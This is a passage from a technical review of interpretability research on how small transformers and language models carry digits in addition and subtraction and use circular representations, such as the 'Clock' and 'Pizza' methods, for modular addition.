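At least a partial staircase appears in 164 heads in Alpaca, 190 in Llemma and 239 in Zephyr. Ablating two of these heads in each model cut accuracy to 17 per cent in Alpaca, 30 in Llemma and 34 in Zephyr. Kruthoff found these pairs by taking the eight heads that showed the pattern most often and ablating pairs of them until one made a difference. The result shows that the chosen heads matter for addition, but not what they compute, because ablating a head that only copies digits to the answer would lower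 accuracy just as much.

PCA on Llemma gave some further support. From about layer 15 onwards, the residual stream separates column sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, and columns that receive a carry from those that don't. At the third digit of the answer, the MLP in layer 25 regroups the problems from the first arrangement to the second, much as the small networks do. Kruthoff calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Kruthoff didn't intervene on these directions, so it isn't clear that Llemma uses them to add.

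### Why the two accounts differ

Quirke and Barez, like Kruthoff, find that attention matches up the digits column by column, that the network treats a sum of 9 as a special case, and that an MLP makes the final adjustment for the carry.

Much of the difference comes from the number of layers. In a one-layer model, the attention heads can only fetch digits, so a single MLP has to both work out the carry and add it. A two-layer model can first work out what happens in each column and then move the results to where it uses them. One component can therefore determine where the carries go, and another can add them.

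The output format matters less. Kruthoff also trained two-layer decoders, which, like Quirke and Barez's network, write one digit at a time and can attend only to earlier tokens. These decoders use the same four steps and still have a decision head and a final MLP that adds the carry. The staircases move because information about the first number now has to travel forward to the second.

Kruthoff's one-layer networks are harder to explain. They formed staircases quite suddenly during training, but they never reached perfect accuracy, and PCA showed no grouping by whether a column receives a carry. Quirke and Barez's proposed method would have worked, because three columns are enough to solve any three-digit sum. A one-layer network therefore won't necessarily learn the best method that one layer allows. Kruthoff's networks may not have learned this one because they had only two heads, which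 makes it awkward to keep three columns apart.

The sums in Kruthoff's three-digit experiments stay below 1000, so a carry never has to pass through more than one 9. Success on them therefore doesn't show that a network can solve the longer cascades that Quirke and Barez's networks failed on. Kruthoff trained a two-layer network on four-digit sums, which do test this because a carry from the units can pass through both the tens and the hundreds. That network also reached perfect accuracy. Ablating its final MLP made every digit that needed a carry wrong, and adding 1 to each of those digits corrected them all.

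But Kruthoff describes the decision head in that network as bringing information from the column to the right. When two adjacent columns each sum to 9, the digits in the right-hand one don't determine whether it produces a carry. The network must get that information from columns further right, and Kruthoff doesn't trace how.

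## How does a small transformer carry a one across many digits?

The one-layer network lost any carry that had to pass through more than one 9. A second layer is enough to fix this. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained two-layer networks and tried to account for every step of the calculation. They called these networks "known-good", meaning that they understood the algorithm and the circuits, had tested every kind of rare case, and had measured at most one error in a million sums.

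*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the expanded and renamed 2026 version of the paper, covers many more networks, uses stricter causal tests and aims for "calibrated confidence" in the algorithm.

### Forty-six networks

The 2026 version covers 16 networks that only add, 7 that only subtract and 23 "mixed" networks that do both. Nearly all have two or three layers, with three or four attention heads per layer, and they work with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Training one takes at most an hour on a single graphics chip.

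Of these networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million on every operation they learned: 13 addition networks, 14 mixed networks and 2 that only subtract. Nine addition networks made no errors in a million sums, although their true error rates could still be as high as about 3.7 per million. The networks in the accurate group handle numbers of at most 13 digits. A 14-digit network made 199 errors per million, but a 15-digit network that trained for longer made 10, just missing the cut-off.

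Subtraction seems harder to learn. Five of the seven subtraction-only networks made between 487 and 6,672 errors per million. Many networks trained on both addition and subtraction subtracted far more accurately, but most of them also had an extra layer and an extra head, so it isn't clear that learning addition helped.

Random tests on long numbers almost never include the longest carry cascades, so error counts alone can't show whether a network handles every cascade. Researchers also have to examine the network's mechanism.

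### One sum, position by position

Quirke and colleagues give their most complete map for a two-layer network, with three heads per layer, that adds five-digit numbers. The first number occupies positions 0 to 4, the plus sign position 5, the second number positions 6 to 10, and "=" position 11. The network must produce the leading digit of the answer at "=", so by then it must have computed whether a carry comes out of the top column.

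Take 36475 + 63528 = 100003, where the units produce a carry and every other column sums to 9. According to the map, the network works as follows:

| Position | Token there | What the network works out | In this sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Carry status of the hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9, uncertain |
| 9 | 2 | Carry status of the tens | 7 + 2 = 9, uncertain |
| 10 | 8 | Resolved carry out of the tens | 5 + 8 = 13, so the tens pass on a 1 |
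| 11 | = | Resolved carries out of the thousands and ten-thousands | Both are 1, so the network writes 1 |
| 12 | 1 | Ten-thousands digit | 9 + 1, so it writes 0 |
| 13 | 0 | Thousands digit | 9 + 1, so it writes 0 |
| 14 | 0 | Hundreds digit | 9 + 1, so it writes 0 |
| 15 | 0 | Tens digit | 9 + 1, so it writes 0 |
| 16 | 0 | Units digit | It writes 3 |

This network starts useful computation three tokens before "=", whereas the one-layer network did none until "=". It could process the two highest columns even earlier, since their digits are available by positions 6 and 7, but it processes them at "=". By then only a few statuses remain to combine, so the leading digit is ready in time.

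From position 12 onwards, the computation is more uniform. Two first-layer heads together supply the digit sum, the third supplies the carry (which the units digit doesn't need), and the MLPs combine the sum and carry.

The map was the third attempt. In one earlier version, Quirke and colleagues assumed that the network stores the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18. When that hypothesis failed their tests, they replaced the sums with the three carry statuses, which are more compact. They built the new version around the results of ablation, PCA and activation patching. For example, ablating one head at position 10 damages the hundreds digit of the answer and every digit above it, but not the tens or the units, as expected if the head helps find the carry out of the tens.

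The hundreds digit depends on the carry out of the tens, which the network has already computed at position 10. Patching shows that the network doesn't simply reuse that value. At position 14, a head attends to the two tens digits again, and the earlier value matters only when the two results disagree. In the example, the second calculation gives only 7 + 2 = 9, so the network uses the value from position 10. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network first learned to check the next column, which is right about nine times in ten, and later learned to use the more accurate value from position 10 for the exceptions.

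Some details of the map are guesses. The PCA plot for the head at position 10 could show either two groups of problems or three. The plots cover only attention heads, so results in the map are often attributed to a head and an MLP jointly. Quirke and colleagues also wrote the algorithm as a computer program, which did a million additions without an error. This confirms that the algorithm is correct, but not that the network follows it.

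The map also shows a first-layer head at "=" combining statuses that the first layer found at positions 8 to 10, which is impossible because a first-layer head reads only the original tokens. Only second-layer heads can fetch results from other positions, and the map doesn't list any. The ablation results for a similar five-digit network, whose answers begin with a plus sign, suggest where they belong. In that network, one second-layer head matters for the leading digit and another for the next three digits. So the map may have the right quantities but leave out some of the connections between them.

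### What the accurate networks share

Mapping dozens of networks by hand would take too long, so Quirke and colleagues automated the search. They describe each small task by the conditions a node must meet. For instance, a node might have to attend to both hundreds digits, affect the thousands digit of the answer, and matter for some types of problem but not others. A program lists the nodes in each network that meet these conditions.

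Quirke and colleagues describe a whole algorithm in the same way, as a set of tasks with rules about where each must happen. A column's digit sum must be available where the network writes that digit, and the carry statuses of all columns must be available by the time it writes the leading digit. All 27 accurate addition and mixed networks satisfy these conditions, and this is what they mean by a shared "skeleton".

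The skeleton leaves a lot open. In one six-digit network whose answers start with a plus sign, the statuses appear in an almost random order:

- at the tens digit of the second number, the hundreds and the tens
- at the units digit, the thousands
- at "=", the units, and the tens for a second time
- at the plus sign, the two highest columns

The second check of the tens is redundant. Several other nodes are also redundant because they test whether a column produces a carry on its own, which the status already shows. Other accurate networks don't have these nodes.

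Part of the search's result was almost certain in advance, because any left-to-right method needs every digit of both numbers before it writes the first digit of the answer. The search also found that the networks handle digits in pairs, column by column, and that ablating a node affects the digits and problem types that the algorithm predicts. These findings are more informative, but a network that compared two-digit sums with 100 would also have to attend to those pairs and might pass many of the same tests.

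The PCA plots are better evidence for carry statuses. Their shapes differed from head to head, but the groups always matched the three statuses. But Quirke and colleagues made these plots for only a few networks. For most of the 27, the evidence comes from the automated search and ablation, and the maps become less detailed as the networks get larger.

Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, found similar categories with a different method. They trained a small two-layer network on six-digit arithmetic and had it select one of 30 codes before each answer digit. Each code adds its own learned vector to the residual stream. The training rewarded codes that helped to predict the answer, but it included no labels for carries. The network ended up using 23 of the codes. For more than half of those, a single task from Quirke and colleagues' list accounted for at least 70 per cent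 of the code's uses.

In 959271 + 040756 = 1000027, for example, a carry from the tens passes through four columns that sum to 9, and the network used the same code at each step. Removing all the codes reduced its accuracy from 95.5 to 0.1 per cent.

That large drop shows that the network depends on its codes, but removing them all at once can't show what any one code does. Swapping single codes is a better test. On problems with many carries, changing the code at one answer position corrected 27 to 31 per cent of the wrong answers. Still, Yu and colleagues gave their network a short list of discrete codes, which encourages it to sort problems into categories. An ordinary network has no such list, so it might handle carries less tidily.

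### Does the network use the resolved carry?

A carry status depends on one column, so it's fairly easy to find. The resolved carry can depend on a column many places away, and earlier work had not located it. Quirke and colleagues used activation patching to look for it in an addition network and a mixed network for six-digit numbers, and in one of each for eight-digit numbers.

In 347 + 251 = 598, the hundreds column receives no carry. In 347 + 256 = 603, it receives one that starts in the units and passes through the tens. The two problems differ only in the units digit of the second number. Copying the resolved carry from the second problem into the first, at the point where the network writes the hundreds digit, should change the 5 to a 6 and leave the other digits the same. Patching had this effect in the four networks.

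Such a swap might change the answer only because any foreign activation could disturb it. The controls therefore use donor problems in which the column that decides the carry has the same carry outcome as in the original. For 347 + 251, a matched donor could be 347 + 250, where the units again produce no carry. If the patched activations convey the carry, a swap from this donor should not change the hundreds digit.

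The clearest figures come from subtraction in the six-digit mixed network, where the equivalent of a carry is a borrow. Three last-layer heads deliver the borrow to the position where the network uses it. When Quirke and colleagues patched all three heads together, the digit changed every time, except with matched donors, when it never changed. Patching any one head had almost no effect, because the other two still delivered the original borrow. Their node map, which relied on ablating one node at a time, had missed these heads for the same reason.

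In the eight-digit mixed network, one head does most of the carry computation. But redundancy doesn't disappear as networks get larger. In the addition networks, the difference in effect between ablating all the nodes that share a task and ablating just one of them is greater at 13 digits than at 5, so the extra nodes aren't just spare capacity in networks too big for short sums.

An MLP in the last layer then combines the carry with the digit sum. Its response to the carry signal is a step function, so the answer digit stays the same until the signal reaches a threshold, then changes to the next digit. This step appears in networks of every size tested, always at the position that outputs the digit.

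Probes detect a resolved carry only when the network is about to use it, which Quirke and colleagues call "lazy propagation". In principle, every resolved carry could be ready at "=", because the network works them all out on its way to the leading digit. The delay is two tokens in networks that add five- and six-digit numbers and three tokens in those that add eight-digit numbers.

This can't be true of the carry that becomes the leading digit, because the network needs that carry before it writes anything. For the lower digits, the claim fits the five-digit map rather well. In that map, the network also recomputes carries at the positions where it writes the thousands and hundreds digits, instead of storing one set of results and reusing it.

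With 10 to 13 digits, the probes can barely separate "carry" from "no carry" in the activations, even though the networks still add correctly. Quirke and colleagues think the networks may use a place-value code that gives lower columns less weight, so their effects become too small to see in long numbers.

In a simple version of such a code, each "yes" counts as 1, each "no" as −1 and each "uncertain" as 0, and each column has twice the weight of the one below it. The highest column that isn't uncertain then outweighs everything below it, so the total is positive exactly when there is a carry. An attention head could add up the weighted statuses and an MLP could check whether the total is above zero, so the network would not have to pass the carry from column to column. With 13 columns, the lowest would have 1/4096 of the weight of the highest, which could be why a probe has trouble.

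The probe results are consistent with such a code but don't show what weights a network uses. Such a code would fit the step-function response, but so would a network that added the lower digits themselves and compared the total with a threshold. Quirke and colleagues also say they haven't found a head that picks out the deciding column. They have good evidence that the resolved carry reaches the right place and changes the digit there, but they know less about how the network resolves it.

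### What stays the same and what changes

The accurate addition and mixed networks all find the digit sums, find the statuses, and bring a carry to the position that writes each digit. In these networks, a node before "=" often contributes to several answer digits, while the nodes at each position after "=" contribute to only one.

Different networks assign tasks to attention heads differently. Some use one head to find a digit sum, and others split the task between two. Training time can also change the size of a circuit. Two networks for five-digit addition started from the same random seed, and neither made an error in a million sums. The one trained for 15,000 steps used 30 attention heads, counting a head once for each position where it was used, while the one trained for 40,000 steps used 22.

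In the mixed networks, the carry or borrow is sometimes already in the residual stream at the position that needs it, and sometimes a last-layer head has to move it there. Which of these happens depends on the type of question and on how many columns the carry passes through.

A circuit diagram from one network is therefore a poor guide to which head does which job in another. The tasks are a better guide to how the other network adds, at least among networks that share a design and were trained on similar data. These networks have only about 10 million parameters, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in this way.

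### How addition nodes learn to subtract

Subtraction has a similar structure. In each column, the network must compute the difference between two digits and determine whether the column borrows from its left-hand neighbour. A column always borrows if its first digit is smaller than its second, and never borrows if the first is larger. If the two are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right borrows from it, so equal digits have the same role as digits that sum to 9 in addition.

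Changing one digit of a subtraction question can change most of the answer if it makes the answer negative. For example, 10009 − 10000 is 9, but 10009 − 20000 is −9991. Quirke and colleagues treat addition, subtraction with a positive answer and subtraction with a negative answer as three separate types of question.

To see whether a network would reuse what it had learned, they copied the weights of a trained addition network into a larger, untrained one. They then trained the larger network on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition. In one six-digit example, 96 nodes matter for the final network's answers, and 48 of them came from the addition network. Ablation shows which types of question each node helps with:

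| Type of question | Nodes used, of 96 | Copied nodes used, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

Most of the copied nodes help with more than one type of question. A head that originally found a column's digit sum typically also learns to find the difference for both kinds of subtraction, and nodes that found carry statuses also learn to find borrows. Quirke and colleagues saw the same sharing in mixed networks that started from random weights, so it isn't just a result of copying.

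The network seems to compute several possible results at once and later select the right one. In the six-digit mixed network, one head attends to the operation sign in the question and the sign of the answer at almost every position where the network outputs a digit. When Quirke and colleagues patched the whole state that makes the selection into a subtraction problem, the network output the correct digit for addition 96 per cent of the time. They also looked for a single direction in the activations to switch between the two operations, but found none that worked even once.

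The network represents the borrow along nearly the same direction in both kinds of subtraction (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The direction for the carry in addition is almost unrelated to the borrow direction, with a similarity of about 0.21. So although the network uses the same nodes for carrying and borrowing, it doesn't simply treat a borrow as a carry. These results come from a single network.

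Experiments that kept the copied parts fixed also suggest that the nodes have to change. In one version, Quirke and colleagues restored the original attention heads every 100 training steps. The network still learned both operations, with 3 errors per million in addition and 8 in subtraction. When they restored the MLPs as well, subtraction errors rose to 3,120 per million. This is weak evidence because there was only one network of each kind, but it fits the idea that the heads can keep fetching the same pairs of digits while the MLPs learn to do something new with them.

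The mixed networks are almost always right, but they use a cruder rule alongside their exact method. At position 0, with only the first digit of the first number available, they begin to estimate the sign of the answer. An 8 or a 9 makes a positive answer more likely. This rule is sometimes wrong, so later calculations have to override it.

### A separate place for the carry

Carrying is harder in multiplication than in addition. In the product of two four-digit numbers, a column can contain four products of digits, and the incoming carry can be as large as 30. A network has to represent a carry with many possible values instead of just 0 or 1.

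*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, an October 2026 study, found that the format of the digits can determine whether a small network learns to carry across many digits. The researchers trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million multiplications, without letting them write out any working. With the digits next to each other, the network got 1 per cent of the products completely right. With a space between adjacent digits, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 per cent right.

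The network predicts each answer digit at the space just before it. When the researchers plotted the network's activations at that space for many problems, the points lay on a ring. In the middle layers, the angle around the ring varies with the size of the incoming carry. In the last layer, the points group by answer digit instead.

To test whether the network uses this "dial", the researchers copied the activations at the space from one problem into another with a different incoming carry. Both problems had the same sum of digit products in the column, so only the carry should make a difference. For the thousands digit, replacing a carry of 10 with a carry of 5 produced the digit implied by the new carry in 46 per cent of cases after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. With carries that differed by other amounts, the digit shifted by the right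 amount in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

Other columns are less straightforward. For the ten-thousands digit, patching the space before that digit does nothing until after the fifth layer, and then works in only 15 per cent of cases. Patching the space before the next higher digit works more often, in 36 to 39 per cent of cases at the third and fourth layers. That higher digit depends on the same carry, so the network seems to assemble the carry there first and then pass it on. The researchers haven't identified the heads that move it.

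Because the matched problems have the same column sums, the space could hold the column's total after the carry instead of the carry itself, and patching would give the same results. The remaining errors are nearly always off by one, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A slight error in the carry would produce them, and so would a slight error in the final digit, because the network represents the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle.

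It's also unclear why the spaces help. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network somewhere to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. But spaces nearly double the length of the sequence, which gives the network more positions to calculate in, and they may also help it line up the digits. The study tested no other separators and trained only one network without spaces.

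Quirke and colleagues added an extra position to addition problems by putting a plus sign at the start of each answer, but this changed neither the accuracy nor the algorithm. A carry is only ever 0 or 1, so it may be small enough to share a position with a digit.

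## Why do some networks add by rotating points on circles?

Adding the digits in a column and keeping only the last digit of the sum, such as 5 for 7 and 8, is addition modulo 10. Hours on a clock face add the same way, but modulo 12.

Small networks trained on modular addition often learn to place the numbers on circles and combine the angles, much as a clock adds hours by turning its hand. Pretrained language models also have circular patterns in their representations of ordinary numbers, but it's much harder to show that they use those circles to add.

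### Adding angles

One way to add mod n is to give each number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, and then add the angles. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go around the circle. With n = 10 and k = 1, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle of 5.

A network works with vectors, so it can store a point on the circle as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles, though. That takes the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

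- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates of 7 are (−0.31, −0.95) and those of 8 are (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.31 × 0.31) − (−0.95 × −0.95) = −1, and the second gives 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, so the answer is again 5.

The network then has to score every possible answer c, which takes one more identity:

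- cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Scoring the candidates is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c, and the output weights can store them. The hard part is the earlier step, where the network has to multiply a term that depends on a by one that depends on b.

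With only one frequency, the neighbours of the correct answer score nearly as high as the answer itself. Adding the scores from a second frequency fixes this. Here are the scores for 7 + 8 mod 10 with k = 1 and with k = 3, where each step is 108°:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
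| k = 3 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.19 to 1.5.

### The method in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers mod 113. Each number is a single token, so there are no digits and no carries. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but began to get new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This late, sudden improvement is called grokking.

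When Nanda and colleagues broke the embeddings down into waves, they found only six frequencies with large components, five of which mattered in later parts of the network (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the cos(w(a + b − c)) terms for those five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Most neurons also followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

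A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so the researchers also altered its computations and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from the fitted formulas didn't change accuracy. When the researchers deleted the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines from the MLP's output, the network did worse than random guessing.

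Because the researchers knew the frequencies, they could also track the circuit as it formed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the network gradually came to depend on these frequencies, while its performance on new pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought the network learned the new method thousands of passes later than it did.

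### The Clock and the Pizza

An ordinary MLP layer can't easily multiply two of its inputs, because it starts by adding them with fixed weights. Attention can, because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be uniform, which removes this way of multiplying. Both learned the task and put the numbers on circles, but the second seemed to use a different method. Zhong and colleagues call angle addition the Clock and the new method the Pizza.

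The Pizza method starts by averaging the two points. In the mod-10 example, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is inside the circle at 270°. The midpoint between 1 and 4 is at 90°, as is the midpoint between 2 and 3. These pairs all sum to 5 mod 10, and their midpoints lie on the same vertical line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

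The network can get the answer from the midpoint without multiplying a by b. The midpoint's angle, ignoring which side of the centre it is on, is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged can easily compute absolute values.

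The two methods give these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the Pizza method bad at adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints for 0 + 5 and 1 + 6 are both at the centre, although the answers are 5 and 7. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

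Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by keeping only one circle in the embeddings of the uniform-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4 per cent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got everything right with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

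They also compared how well the two formulas fitted the uniform-attention network's scores. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula can therefore fit fairly well even when the network doesn't follow it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a cleaner version of this check, in which each formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores generated by the other. This figure is 8/π², the overlap that remains when the extra factor is averaged over all angles. So a researcher who fits only the Clock formula and gets 80 per cent has learned very little about which method the network uses.

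Whether a network learns Pizza or Clock depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from uniform to fully learned and saw a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened closer to fully learned attention. Some networks may use both methods, each on different circles.

The two well-understood methods may not be typical, because many networks used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers met a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In the non-circular examples that Zhong and colleagues plotted, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. They left these networks for later work.

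### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

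That works because 91 = 7 × 13, but networks also learn addition mod 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave one candidate. In the table above, for example, the candidates with positive scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for k = 1, and 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 for k = 3. Only 5 is in both groups.

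If each frequency narrows the set of possible answers in this way, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in plain MLP networks. They also found that networks trained on addition mod 66 tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact.

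However, they had first expected the exact theorem, and loosened it when they found that networks often learned just one frequency that divides the modulus. The looser template describes what the frequencies accomplish together, so two networks could both fit it while combining a and b quite differently.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers go much further and argue that the Clock doesn't arise in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and applied PCA to the inputs of all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza method. The Clock method should have put them on the edge of a circle.

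They have a mathematical reason to expect this. In the first layer, the input to a typical neuron is approximately the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the points must form a disc. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that receive a and b side by side instead of added together. Neither case allows a Clock. To check the phases, they trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. With both kinds of attention, the two numbers were usually equal or close together, as expected if the phases match. The two kinds of network were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

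This is good evidence that the two networks start in the same way, but it doesn't explain why their outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation overall. The ratio was 0.17 in their Pizza example and 0.85 in their Clock example. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had ratios between 0.976 and 0.990. Perhaps later weights cancel the dependence on a − b in some networks and leave it in others. If so, whether to say the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm should be.

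### Using one circuit for numbers and variables

A network can also use such a circuit for more than one kind of problem. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer on problems like "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", with all sums mod 59. The problems had zero, one or two variables.

The network learned a single circuit for these cases. For problems with variables, its two attention layers together look up the assigned values. The second layer then moves the two numbers to the "=" position, where the MLP adds them. The MLP receives almost the same vector for 3 + 4 as for two variables with the values 3 and 4.

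Exoo and colleagues then isolated the part of the network that does the adding. They took the two vectors that the second attention layer would deliver for each pair of numbers, added them, and passed the result through the MLP and the output step. This fragment got 99.94 per cent of all pairs right. The inputs to its neurons closely matched the sum of two waves that McCracken and colleagues describe. The circuit also begins as the Pizza does, because the MLP receives a plain sum of two vectors, but this alone doesn't show whether it finishes the same way.

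Reuse helped the network on combinations it had never seen. The training data left out about 30 per cent of the number pairs in every form, so when 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network still correctly answered 99.4 per cent of a test set of such pairs. It learned to add plain numbers first and to look up variables later, which fits the idea that the second skill builds on the first. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

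### From clock faces to ordinary numbers

Ordinary sums don't wrap around. A circle with ten steps gives 5 for 7 + 8 and loses the carry. On a circle with a hundred steps, 15 and 5 are in different places, but each step is only 3.6°, so 15 and 16 are hard to tell apart. A network can avoid both problems by using several circles at once, much as a clock uses its hour hand for the rough time and its minute hand for the exact time. Circles with long periods give the approximate size of a number, and those with short periods give remainders, such as the last digit (period 10) or whether the number is even (period 2).

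Pretrained language models contain such circles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a model's vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on repeat at each period, and found sharp peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They found similar waves, called Fourier features, in the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and interventions showed that the model's answers depend on them. On their account, the long-period features give an approximate answer and the short-period features make it more precise.

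Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the whole pattern as a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily forward. In their model, each number's position has nine coordinates. One grows steadily with the number, and the other eight form four pairs that go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add by applying the Clock method to numbers represented as helices. In GPT-J, a language model from 2021, the numbers a and b arrive at the last token as two helices. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into scores for the answer. They located these layers with activation patching. At some layers, the nine coordinates of the a + b helix reproduced the last token's activations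 better than 27 principal components did, even though PCA fits its components to the data and the helix's shape is fixed in advance.

They also found the a + b helix in two other models, and took this as "compelling evidence" that all three use the Clock. That conclusion is too strong, because the helix shows how a model represents the answer, while the Clock is a claim about how the model computes it. The Pizza method also ends with the cosine and sine of a + b, scaled by the extra factor. So would a method that looked up the answer and then wrote it in this format. The GPT-J experiments show where the answer appears, but telling these methods apart would require testing how the MLPs combine a and b.

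### Spikes that mean very little

The spikes are weaker evidence than they look. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every language model they examined, and also in simple word embeddings from before the era of language models. They also found spikes without using any model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text. Those spikes are at periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people like round numbers.

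To find out what the spikes mean, Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a linear probe to read a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder mod 10, the probe scored 85 on a transformer. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, it did no better than chance, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10.

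This is possible because a spike at period 10 means only that, when numbers are grouped by their last digit, the groups' average embeddings are far apart. The embeddings within each group may still scatter widely in the same directions. If they do, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat chance without some power at the relevant period, and that even an arbitrarily large spike doesn't guarantee success.

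They also changed the training text to see where the structure comes from. In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The spikes remained, but the probe did no better than chance. In another, they swapped numbers between passages, which separated the numbers from their usual context, and the probe's score for mod 10 fell from 85 to 29. So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the spikes, but the readable remainders come largely from the context in which numbers appear.

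The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training, mattered only moderately here. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW.

The choice of optimiser mattered much more for networks trained only on addition, and how much it mattered depended on whether numbers took up more than one token. These networks had one token for each number from 0 to 999. When the training problems had numbers of up to nine digits, networks trained with either optimiser developed clear spikes, and the probes were nearly perfect for remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. When all the sums stayed below 1000, so that every number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance, and the spikes varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. One AdamW run learned to add, while another never generalised. There were only two runs per setting, but the contrast is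 large.

Fu and colleagues attribute the rotation to wrap-around at 1000. In a long sum, each answer token is the sum of two tokens plus any carry, mod 1000, so the network has to learn modular addition. A sum below 1000 never wraps around, so the network can represent numbers in any way that works.

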